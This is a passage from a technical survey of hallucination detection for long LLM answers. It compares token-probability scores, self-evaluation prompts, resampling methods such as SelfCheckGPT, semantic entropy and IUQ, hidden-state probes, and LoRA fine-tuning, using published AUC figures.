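Fan and colleagues come closest to a middle case. They scored claims in biographies and matched each claim to its tokens in the original answer. The score (apparently an AUC) averaged 0.62 for perplexity and 0.64 for the highest token entropy across five open models, with individual models ranging from 0.58 to 0.67. These values are above chance for every model but lower than those for entities on LongFact, which would fit the idea that claims are harder. The topics and models also differ, so we can't attribute the drop to the change from entities to claims.

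### Differences between models

How well token probability tracks accuracy can depend heavily on the model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the geometric mean of the token probabilities across a whole answer with the share of its claims that were correct. On 500 biographies, the correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which is indistinguishable from zero at that sample size.

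The same thing happened on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.27 for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Sequence probability therefore looks like a fair guide to factuality if only the GPT models are tested, but the Gemini results support Qin and colleagues.

These correlations are for whole answers, so even the high ones don't show that probability can be used to find false claims within an answer. A model might assign lower probabilities to its tokens when writing about obscure people and also make more mistakes about them. The correlation would then be high even if true and false claims within each biography had the same probabilities.

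### Claim-conditioned probability

If different wordings are part of the problem, a detector could try to discount them. Fadeeva and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Their score, *claim-conditioned probability*, needs no further answers from the model. It works like this:

1. Find the tokens in the answer that belong to the claim. For each one, list the most probable alternatives the model had at that position.
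2. Substitute each alternative for the original word. A second, smaller model judges whether the new version has the same meaning as the original, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Add up the probabilities of the options that keep the meaning, including the original word. Divide by the total for the options that either keep the meaning or contradict it. Options that do neither drop out.
4. Multiply the results for all the tokens in the claim. Words such as "the" and "of" count as 1, so they have no effect.

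For the token at position $t$, step 3 is

$$\mathrm{CCP}(y_t) = \frac{\sum_{w \in S} p(w)}{\sum_{w \in S} p(w) + \sum_{w \in C} p(w)},$$

where $S$ is the set of options with the same meaning and $C$ the set of options that contradict it.

If the doubtful verb in the table, "gave", has a probability of 0.20, and "presented", "sent" and "handed" have 0.15 each, the four verbs keep the same meaning and total 0.65. If no alternative contradicts that meaning, the verb's score is 0.65/0.65, or 1, and it no longer lowers the claim's score. The alternatives to the doubtful date, "1993", are other years, which contradict it. If they share the remaining 0.70, the date's score stays at 0.30. The false claim now ranks below the true one.

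If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong date, the date still scores 0.9. The method also changes only one word at a time, so it can't recognise a paraphrase that reorders the whole sentence. For example, a sentence beginning with "In 1716" could state the same fact as one beginning with "Frederick William I", but comparing the first words wouldn't show this.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian and compared its scores with human annotations. According to Toney-Wails and Wails, it performed comparably to fact-checking with external knowledge. The results were less encouraging in a later comparison by Fan and colleagues, where it averaged 0.65 on biographies, against 0.64 for the highest token entropy and 0.62 for perplexity. It beat entropy on three of the five models, tied on one and lost on Llama-3.3.

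A method designed to discount wording gains only 0.01 over plain entropy. This suggests that confident errors cause more of the failures of output signals than wording does, although the method may miss too many paraphrases.

Another of Fan and colleagues' measures separates the fact from the surrounding text more thoroughly. They turn each claim into short questions, have the model answer them in a new session and calculate the entropy of those answers. On the same five models this averaged 0.72. The change relative to the highest token entropy ranged from a rise of 0.20 for Qwen2 to a fall of 0.04 for Llama-3.3. Short answers leave less room for different wordings, and the new session frees the model from its earlier mistakes, so it is unclear which of the two matters more to the improvement. The method also needs several extra calls to the model for every claim, which removes the main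 advantage of output signals.

### How much signal is left

Token probability and entropy can do better than guessing on long answers, though they may not have done so on the 446 claims in the pilot. Fan and colleagues got 0.62 to 0.65 with claims matched to their tokens, and Obeso and colleagues got 0.64 to 0.76 for entities on the long-answer test sets. Some models, such as the two from Google, may give no usable signal.

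Even where there is a signal, it is too weak for a detector to rely on alone. At a false positive rate of 10% on LongFact, perplexity caught 36% of the hallucinated entities from Llama-3.1-8B and 30% of those from Llama-3.3-70B. On the medical questions, it caught 20% and 24%, respectively. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, a detector with the best of these rates would catch 36 of them, miss 64, and wrongly flag 90 correct entities.

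## Asking the model and sampling it again

The scores in the previous section use probabilities that the model computed while writing its answer. A detector can also ask the model to judge a finished claim or to answer the original prompt again. Neither approach involves training, though Qin and colleagues used labelled claims to choose a threshold for each method.

### Asking for a verdict

The simplest prompt contains one claim and an instruction to answer "True" or "False". Qin and colleagues take the probability of the token "True" as P(factual). For Llama-3-8B, this gave a balanced accuracy of 69.9% on LongFact and 72.3% on biographies.

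This is still a token probability, but it avoids most of the wording problem because the claim is already in the prompt, so the model chooses between two replies instead of among many wordings. If the model is 90% confident of the claim about Peter the Great's gift, "True" should get a probability of about 0.9 whichever of the six wordings the prompt uses, though the wording may still shift the number a little.

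### Asking for a number

Qin and colleagues also asked the model to state the probability that a claim is correct. This did far worse, scoring 53.4% on LongFact and 56.3% on biographies. On a test set of a few hundred claims, 53.4% can't be distinguished from guessing.

They think overconfidence is the likely cause, because models tend to give high probabilities to hallucinated claims too. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because they tuned the threshold. If the model wrote 95% for every true claim and 85% for every false one, a threshold of 90% would separate them perfectly. The probabilities for true and false claims must also overlap, as they would if the model wrote "90%" for nearly everything.

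A written probability also discards information. Under greedy decoding, the model writes only its most probable number, so it writes "90%" whether or not "60%" was almost as probable. One reason the numbers are high, according to *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), is that most evaluations don't reward models for expressing uncertainty honestly.

Larger models do somewhat better. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash on 7,407 claims from long answers about people and other Wikipedia subjects. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 when they gave it after answering and 0.52 to 0.58 when they gave it while answering. A true-or-false prompt reached 0.72 to 0.79. For comparison, Qin and colleagues' 53.4% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55 under the rough conversion used earlier.

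### Reasoning before the verdict

The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers "True" or "False", called *chain-of-thought* prompting. This raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 74.9% on LongFact and from 72.3% to 74.8% on biographies. Three other models gained less on LongFact, ranging from 2.3 points for Mistral-7B to 3.6 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Reasoning can help the model recall related facts. For the claim that the Amber Room reconstruction opened in 1993, it might recall that the opening marked the 300th anniversary of St Petersburg, founded in 1703, which puts the opening in 2003. The model might equally recall something false and accept the claim as a result, but on average the extra text helped. Each verdict also takes longer, because the model writes a paragraph instead of one token.

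### A weaker result for self-evaluation

Obeso and colleagues got much worse results from a similar prompt. They included the whole conversation, picked a sentence from the model's answer and asked for a "Yes" or "No" on whether it contained a hallucination. To keep the labels clear, they used only sentences whose marked entities were all supported or all hallucinated. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers to trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, and Llama-3.3-70B did substantially better than Llama-3.1-8B. Qin and colleagues' 69.9%, from an 8-billion-parameter model, would correspond to an AUC of about 0.77.

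The surrounding text could be the cause, since the model may treat its own earlier mistakes as evidence. But Obeso and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the prompt, and this format worked best of the many they tried. Asking about whole sentences also worked better than asking about single entities.

The labels seem a more likely cause. Self-judging may have raised Qin and colleagues' score, whereas Obeso and colleagues took their labels from Claude and treated unverifiable statements differently. Nobody has separated these effects, but the gap is a reason to suspect that 69.9% is too high.

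### Sampling further answers

A model that made up a date may well make up a different one next time. *SelfCheckGPT* uses this tendency to test claims. In Qin and colleagues' version, the model answers the original prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1.0, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. P(factual) is the share of the new answers that support the claim. If 4 of the 20 also date the reconstruction to 1993, that claim's P(factual) is 0.2.

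Sampling twenty more long answers scored 69.1% on LongFact and 71.9% on biographies. The true-or-false prompt, which needs only a one-word reply, scored less than a point higher on each, a difference too small to mean much.

Other researchers use nearly the same score under the name *claim-response entailment*. A text entails a claim if the claim follows from it. A small language model reads a new answer $y_j$ and the claim $s$, and gives probabilities that the answer entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the average entailment probability over $m$ new answers:

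$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s).$$

A new answer might not mention the reconstruction. This score counts the omission against the claim, which seems wrong when the claim is a true but minor detail. Bouchard and colleagues tried two alternatives. One averages the probability that the new answer does *not* contradict the claim, so an omission counts in the claim's favour. The other divides the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities, so an omission counts neither way. Plain entailment did best in all ten of their comparisons. On biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, it had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.72 for non-contradiction and 0.77 for the ratio. An omission therefore seems to be some evidence that a claim is false, perhaps because a model tends to repeat what it has learned well.

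Entailment also does well on LongFact. Fan and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and found that entailment had an average AUC of 0.72 across six models. On biographies, it averaged 0.83. Perplexity and token entropy averaged only about 0.55 on LongFact, close to Qin and colleagues' result for output signals and well below the biography figures in the previous section.

Zhao and colleagues report only 0.61 to 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT, partly on biographies. They used different models, but the two methods count almost the same thing, so such a large gap suggests that implementation details matter a great deal.

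### A comparison of resampling methods

Bouchard and colleagues ran the widest comparison of these methods. Five models answered 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts on science and geography, giving one answer to test and ten more to compare it with. Gemini-2.5-Flash then split the answers into claims and labelled each claim by checking it against a Wikipedia article. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

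| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: entailment by new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claim: graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim: turned into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Claim: stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sentence: entailment by new answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Sentence: matched with similar sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
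| Sentence: turned into questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

The graph methods collect the distinct claims from all the answers and link each claim to every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's links gives the same information as simple entailment, but other measures also use the rest of the graph. *Closeness centrality*, for instance, is high for a claim that is few steps from all the other claims and answers. Two claims with three links each can therefore get different scores, depending on how many other claims their three answers share with the remaining answers.

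This refinement adds very little. The best claim-level AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across the ten combinations of model and dataset, and simple entailment was always within 0.01 of the best score.

It also needs fewer samples than Qin and colleagues used. Going from one new answer to three raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

### Why sentences are harder than claims

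The best AUC for sentences was 0.716, well below the 0.80 for claims. A sentence with five facts is false if any one of them is false, so only 35% to 53% of the biography sentences were fully correct, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims. A new answer entails the sentence only if it contains all five facts. A true sentence can therefore get the same low score as a sentence with one wrong date, because the new answers left out one detail.

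Some of the difference may also come from noisier sentence labels. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of the claims but only 82% to 85% of the sentences.

### Semantic entropy

Simple entailment compares a claim with whole new answers, which may or may not cover the same point. *Semantic entropy* can address the point directly. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to long answers in 2024, and Bouchard and colleagues describe the procedure, which works like this for the Amber Room date:

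1. Take one claim from the answer, such as "A reconstruction of the Amber Room opened in the Catherine Palace in 1993".
2. Have a language model write a question that the claim answers: "When did the reconstruction of the Amber Room open?"
3. Put the question to the original model several times, sampling a new reply each time.
4. Group replies that entail each other. "2003" and "It opened in 2003" go into the same group.
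5. Compute the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the replies as its probability.

If five of ten replies give 1993, three give 2003 and two give 1979, the entropy is 1.03, the same as in the earlier example with token probabilities. Unlike in that example, different ways of writing the same year count together.

Obeso and colleagues used a version without the question. They cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten short continuations from that point and grouped them by meaning. On LongFact, this gave an AUC of 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. These AUCs were no better than those from the token entropy of the original answer. One possible reason is that all ten continuations start from the same text and may repeat an error in it.

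Results with the question step vary widely. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy for claims had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.63 on biographies and 0.54 to 0.57 on science and geography. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.85 for their long-answer version. They used GPT-5-mini to judge entailment, while Bouchard and colleagues used a much smaller model, and the two groups also tested different models. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which measures entropy on a graph of claims and answers, did slightly better, at 0.81 to 0.86, but they didn't compare it with other graph methods on long answers.

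### When a claim makes a bad question

Bouchard and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the questions. One of their example claims is "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model could give a different correct answer each time, and the disagreement would make a true claim look false. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the wording reveals it.

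The original sentence lists all five professions, so it supports a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" This helps explain why turning sentences into questions worked better than doing the same with claims in seven of the ten combinations, even though sentences are harder to judge. The Amber Room date doesn't have this problem, because a reconstruction opens only once. Farquhar and colleagues also split answers into larger pieces than Bouchard and colleagues, and got better results.

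Bouchard and colleagues reject the yes-or-no question as meaningless, but Qin and colleagues use a nearly identical true-or-false question. Agreement among replies is uninformative if the model says "yes" every time, but Qin and colleagues measure the probability of "True", which can still vary from claim to claim. On LongFact, this probability detected hallucinations as well as sampling 20 new answers did.

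The version that Bouchard and colleagues tested has another gap. It checks whether the new replies agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the claim. If the answer gives 1993 and every new reply gives 2003, the claim still looks reliable.

### What each method costs

The answers in Bouchard and colleagues' study had about 25 claims each. The table uses their formulas for the number of model calls needed to check a 25-claim answer, assuming ten new answers for the resampling methods. It also includes the prompts from Qin and colleagues for comparison. Every count includes one call to split the answer into claims.

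| Method | Calls to a language model | Entailment comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 26 | 0 |
| Reasoning, then true or false | 26 | 0 |
| Claim-response entailment | 11 | 250 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 31 | about 750 |
| One question per claim, six replies each | 176 | 125 |

A true-or-false reply is one token, while a new long answer can be hundreds. The comparisons take little compute if a small model does them, but would take far more if a large model had to read each new answer once per claim. With five new answers instead of ten, claim-response entailment needs 6 calls and 125 comparisons and performs almost as well. Bouchard and colleagues recommend it as the default, though they left methods based on token probabilities out of their claim-level comparison.

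### When every sample repeats the error

All the resampling methods assume that false claims vary more than true ones. This assumption can fail, as in Fan and colleagues' example of the biography built around a wrong profession. When they sampled more biographies of the same person, the results were very similar, so agreement made the false claims look well supported. The model's uncertainty appeared only when they asked about the profession separately.

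Their method, IUQ, therefore adds an interrogation to the usual resampling:

1. Sample five long answers and split them into claims.
2. Write up to three short questions about each claim.
3. Have the model answer each question several times in a new session, where it can't see the long answer.
4. Ask the model how far these replies contradict the claim and the claims before it. The *faithfulness* $F$ of a claim is 1 if there is no contradiction and 0 if there is nothing else.
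5. Carry doubt forward. An unfaithful claim also lowers confidence in later claims, with an effect that fades with distance.
6. Combine this with $S$, the share of sampled answers that entail the claim.

Unlike the question method that Bouchard and colleagues tested, IUQ would catch an answer that gives 1993 when the new replies all give 2003. Steps 5 and 6 use these formulas for the $i$-th claim:

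$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}, \qquad U(c_i) = S(c_i)\,W(c_i).$$

The paper calls $U$ an uncertainty score, but the second formula can't be right as printed, because it multiplies $S$, which rises with support, by $W$, which rises with doubt. A claim that every sample supports and no reply contradicts gets $1 \times 0 = 0$ if the claims before it are also faithful. A claim that no sample supports also gets 0, however strongly the replies contradict it. The published code is a better basis for reproducing the method.

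IUQ's average AUC was 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for simple entailment and 0.841 for closeness centrality. On LongFact the figures were 0.740, 0.723 and 0.714, respectively. The gains are small, but IUQ beat both alternatives on every model and dataset except GPT-4o's biographies, where closeness centrality was ahead by 0.001. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than closeness centrality.

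Most of the gain comes from the interrogation. Fan and colleagues tested the parts separately on four models. On biographies, simple entailment averaged 0.825, adding the contradiction check raised this to 0.849, and carrying doubt forward raised it only to 0.856. The gain on LongFact may be smaller because its topics are better known. Average faithfulness there was 0.91 to 0.97, so the replies seldom contradicted the claims, whereas on biographies it fell as low as 0.68.

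Asking the model questions in a new session can expose errors that came from the surrounding text, but not errors it learned in training. If a model has firmly learned that the reconstruction opened in 1993, it will probably write 1993 in every new answer, repeat it under questioning and reply "True" when asked to judge the claim.

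## Training a probe on hidden states

The methods covered so far judge a claim by the model's probabilities or by what it writes when prompted. A probe is a classifier that instead uses the model's hidden states, learning from labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany false claims. Azaria and Mitchell developed an early one in 2023, and Su and colleagues introduced a version in 2024 that needs no hand-labelled examples.

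### From a hidden state to a score

The simplest design is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, but this example uses three. If $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.8, 0.3, -0.4)$ and $b = -0.5$, then $w \cdot h$ is 1.1, $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.6 and $p$ is about 0.65. If $p$ is the probability of a hallucination, the penalty is $-\log p$ for each hallucinated example and $-\log(1-p)$ for each factual one. This penalty is called *binary cross-entropy* (BCE), and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce it.

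A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) adds layers of weighted sums between the hidden state and the score, each followed by a nonlinear step. It can learn, for instance, that a high value in one dimension makes a hallucination more likely only when another is low. Azaria and Mitchell's design has three such layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units. On Qwen2.5-7B, it has about 959,000 trainable parameters, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe.

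### A probe that reads one claim at a time

Qin and colleagues put each claim into the same true-or-false prompt as before, but trained an MLP on the hidden states instead of using the probability of "True". The model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so they needed a way to reduce these to one vector. They tried four:

- the final token's hidden state in the last layer
- the average over all tokens in the last layer
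- the average of the final token's hidden states across all layers
- the average of the first two vectors.

The researchers used the validation claims to choose the best option and settings such as the learning rate. The probe's balanced accuracy was 74.4% on LongFact and 77.0% on biographies, which is 4.5 and 4.7 points higher than the true-or-false prompt's. Since both methods use the same prompt, the improvement must come from the labelled training claims, the hidden states or both.

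Having the model reason before its verdict does as well as the probe on LongFact (74.9%) with no training, but scores 2.2 points lower on biographies. The probe takes less compute to run, because the model only has to read the claim, not write a paragraph about it. But labeling the probe's training data requires running searches first.

### Which layer and which token

All of Qin and colleagues' options use the last layer or an average over every layer. A single earlier layer might have worked better. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested this with four "observer" models that read finished responses. Averaging the response tokens' hidden states in a well-chosen layer gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80, and using the final layer instead lowered them by 0.05 to 0.08. This is probably because the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and discard some information about the text so far.

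Studies disagree on which layer is best, even for the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found the strongest signal near layer 14 on a set of short questions. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, selected layer 22 through an automatic search, while Obeso and colleagues by default use the layer 95% of the way up, which is layer 30. The best position also varies with model size. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, report a median of 68% of the way up for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and 89% for the largest, again on questions with a single final answer. Anyone building a probe should therefore choose the layer using validation data.

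The choice of token matters at least as much. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging over the response beat reading its second-last token by 0.10 to 0.12. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work by Orgad and colleagues in which probes did much better on the tokens that state the exact answer. It approximates this by reading the last token of the first sentence, because models often answer a question straight away. This doesn't help with the Amber Room answer, where the false date comes in the fourth sentence. Long answers contain many "exact answers" that aren't marked in advance.

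### Scoring every token

Obeso and colleagues apply a linear probe to every token, so they don't have to choose one. The probe outputs $p_i$, the probability that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated entity. The training labels are 1 for tokens in a hallucinated entity and 0 for all others.

Most tokens in an answer lie outside any entity, so a probe could get a low total penalty just by learning that ordinary words are not hallucinated. Training therefore weights tokens inside marked entities ten times as heavily as the rest. This also reduces the effect of errors the annotator misses, because those mislabelled tokens get only a tenth of the weight of tokens in marked entities.

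The labels can also mark correct tokens as hallucinated. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, the text says "born in 2002" but the year should be 2004. The annotator marks the whole phrase as hallucinated, although only the final token, "02", is wrong. The table compares two invented probes on this phrase. Probe A finds the error, while probe B gives every token a slightly raised score.

| | "born" | "in" | "20" | "02" | Sum of token penalties | Penalty on highest score |
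|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
| Probe B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.51 |

Probe B looks four times better when each token is judged separately, because the target score for "born" is also high. But "born in 20" also appears in true phrases, where the target score is low. The model hasn't yet written the wrong digits at that point, so its hidden states may contain little to distinguish the two cases. Probe A does better if only the highest score in the phrase counts.

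Obeso and colleagues combine the two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr).$$

The first sum runs over all tokens, with labels $y_i$ and weights $a_i$ of 10 or 1. The second, called the *span-max loss*, runs over the marked spans, with labels $y_s$. This loss is low for a hallucinated span if at least one token in it scores high, and for a supported span only if every token scores low.

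The setting $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, which shifts weight from the token penalties to the span-max loss. Using the span-max loss from the start would be risky because it corrects only the highest-scoring token in each span, and an untrained probe could give its highest score to any token, including "born". The token penalties first train the probe to roughly recognize hallucinated entities, and the span-max loss then concentrates the score on the most informative token.

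When $\omega$ reaches 1, the first sum disappears, and the loss no longer directly constrains the scores of words outside entities. The published AUCs cover only marked entities, so they wouldn't show a problem with those scores.

### Results on long answers

The table gives the linear probe's results for all five models that Obeso and colleagues tested, with recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

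| Model | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall | LongFact++ AUC | LongFact++ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 65% | 0.89 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 54% | 0.84 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 54% | 0.85 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.85 | 58% | 0.87 | 63% |

The two Llama probes had about 25,000 training answers, and the others had only 2,000 each, so a useful probe doesn't seem to need a huge dataset. On LongFact++ answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was similar for different kinds of entity, such as dates, people and organisations.

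For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scores 59% on LongFact, far above perplexity's 36%, but it still makes many mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, even the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model would catch only about 65 of them and wrongly flag 90 correct entities, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

Qin and colleagues' 74.4% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82 under the rough conversion used earlier. That is close to Obeso and colleagues' 0.85 for a similar model, although the first probe classifies claims and the second classifies entities.

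*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a much weaker signal. Its linear probes on single tokens reached an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, while a set of features computed without hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83. Adding the hidden states to those features made the result worse. On Llama-2-7B, neither the best layer nor a learned combination of all 32 matched the other features, so a bad choice of layer doesn't fully explain the weak signal. The signal may be weaker because this test scores each token separately. Obeso and colleagues take the highest score in each entity, so one informative token per entity can be enough.

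### Scoring while the model writes

A probe on the model's own hidden states can flag an error before the answer is finished. In the Amber Room example, it would work like this:

1. The model picks "1993" as its next token.
2. To choose the token after that, it passes "1993" through its layers, which produces the hidden state the probe needs.
3. The probe computes $p$ from that hidden state. This takes a few thousand multiplications, a negligible amount next to the model's own work.
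4. The interface can highlight the date by the time the full stop appears.

This is called *streaming detection*. Qin and colleagues' probe can't do this because it needs a complete statement, and the model then has to extract the claims and run again on each one.

The streaming score for each token depends only on the text up to that token. If the answer begins "Peter the Great gave the Amber Room to", the probe has already scored "Peter the Great" before the model generates the recipient's name. The reversed roles can therefore affect the score only at the second name.

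### Whether a more complex probe helps

Liang and Wang argue that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns. They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, using the LongFact annotations that Obeso and colleagues released. The MLP had a higher AUC (0.953 against 0.902), but at a false positive rate of 10% the two probes caught nearly the same share of errors (70.2% for the MLP and 68.9% for the linear probe). On medical answers, the linear probe had the higher AUC (0.965 against 0.955) but lower recall.

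These results call for some caution. Liang and Wang score tokens rather than entities. If their test includes ordinary words, a probe can get a high AUC partly by distinguishing entities from other tokens. That might explain why their linear probe scores 0.902 when Obeso and colleagues report 0.838 for the same model. Liang and Wang's accuracy figures also match their AUCs to four decimal places, and they give the best layer for Qwen2.5-7B as 29, though the model has only 28. Removing one of the four parts of their new loss cut the MLP's AUC by 0.37, far more than the gap between the two probes, so a fair comparison would have to train both probes with the same loss.

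Other comparisons favour the simple design. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared the two on 12 combinations of model and dataset and found no difference greater than 0.01. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a linear probe with an AUC of 0.952 matched or beat twelve alternatives. Most of the signal lay along a single direction, the difference between the average hidden state of hallucinated examples and that of factual ones. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Their data are paired examples, which are tidier than claims from long answers, so the signal in those claims may be less simple.

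Changing the hidden states seems to help more than changing the probe. Mrykhin and Malykh insert trainable vectors, typically about five, into the model's input and train them together with a linear probe while the model stays frozen. On trivia questions, this raised the AUC for Qwen3-8B from 0.76 to 0.86. The method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine comparisons, though none of them involved long factual answers.

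### What hidden states add to other signals

A probe can outperform each output signal on its own but add little when combined with all of them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tests this on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. In the other, it answers multiple-choice questions.

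They first built a baseline without hidden states. It uses five sources: the answer, its format, its full text, the prompt, and a group of signals that includes token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. A small classifier turns each source into a score, and another classifier combines the scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe 70% of the way up the model, and measured the change in AUC.

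| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the baseline in this table includes both the option the model chose and the explanation it wrote. Without the explanation, the gain was 0.060.

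The gains on the open-ended task look tiny because the baseline is already almost perfect. They close about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUC of 1, similar to the 16% to 17% for multiple choice.

The open-ended task is also an odd test of hallucination. It counts an answer as correct if the identifier exists, even if it belongs to a different weakness. The same identifiers can appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can learn which ones are fake. For Qwen, using the identifier alone gives an AUC of 0.983. Claims in a long answer are far more varied, so a detector can't memorise them in this way.

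A weak baseline can make hidden states look more valuable than they are. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the probabilities and repeated answers from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUC fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.257. But the resulting AUC of 0.825 was lower than with the full baseline and hidden states together. Hidden states alone do about as well here as the full baseline, which needs six responses to each question, so part of their value is that they avoid repeated sampling.

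The gain from using hidden states is unknown for long answers, because Obeso and colleagues compared their probe only with single, untrained output signals. A classifier trained on the text alone might learn that page numbers in citations are often invented, and a probe could be relying on the same pattern. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels and combined with the output signals would show how much the hidden states contribute.

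### Errors a probe can't see

Hidden states are available only to someone who can run the model's weights. A company that offers its model through an online service usually returns only the text and perhaps some token probabilities. Users of such a service would need to run the answers through a second, open model and probe its hidden states, which takes more computation than probing the original model as it generates the answer.

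Token-level probes also have difficulty with false relations between real entities, such as a claim that reverses who gave the Amber Room to whom. The hidden state at the second name depends on everything before it, so it may contain information about the mistake, but a probe trained with the span-max loss can learn to use that information only if the annotator marked a span there. A claim-level probe has an advantage here because its label covers the entire statement.

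Some errors may leave no trace in the hidden states. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) separates false claims that conflict with information inside the model from those the model cannot recognise. Its detector, which measures how widely the hidden states of a text spread out, targets only the first kind. If the model has firmly learned a wrong date, a probe may find the same pattern for it as for a correct one.

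## Fine-tuning the model as a detector

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the hidden states can adapt to the task, whereas a probe can only use the hidden states the model already computes. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" when given a claim, and it scored higher than every existing method they compared it with. But it beat the probe only slightly, and Obeso and colleagues gained very little from a similar procedure.

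### How LoRA changes a model

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix $W$ takes a vector $x$ and produces $Wx$, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in $W$. Hu et al. proposed a cheaper method, *low-rank adaptation*, in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the *rank*. With a rank of 1, $A$ measures how far $x$ points in one direction, and $B$ adds a proportional amount of one fixed vector to the output. A higher rank allows more such adjustments. Hu et al. chose this form because they suspected that adapting a model to a new task takes only a few of them.

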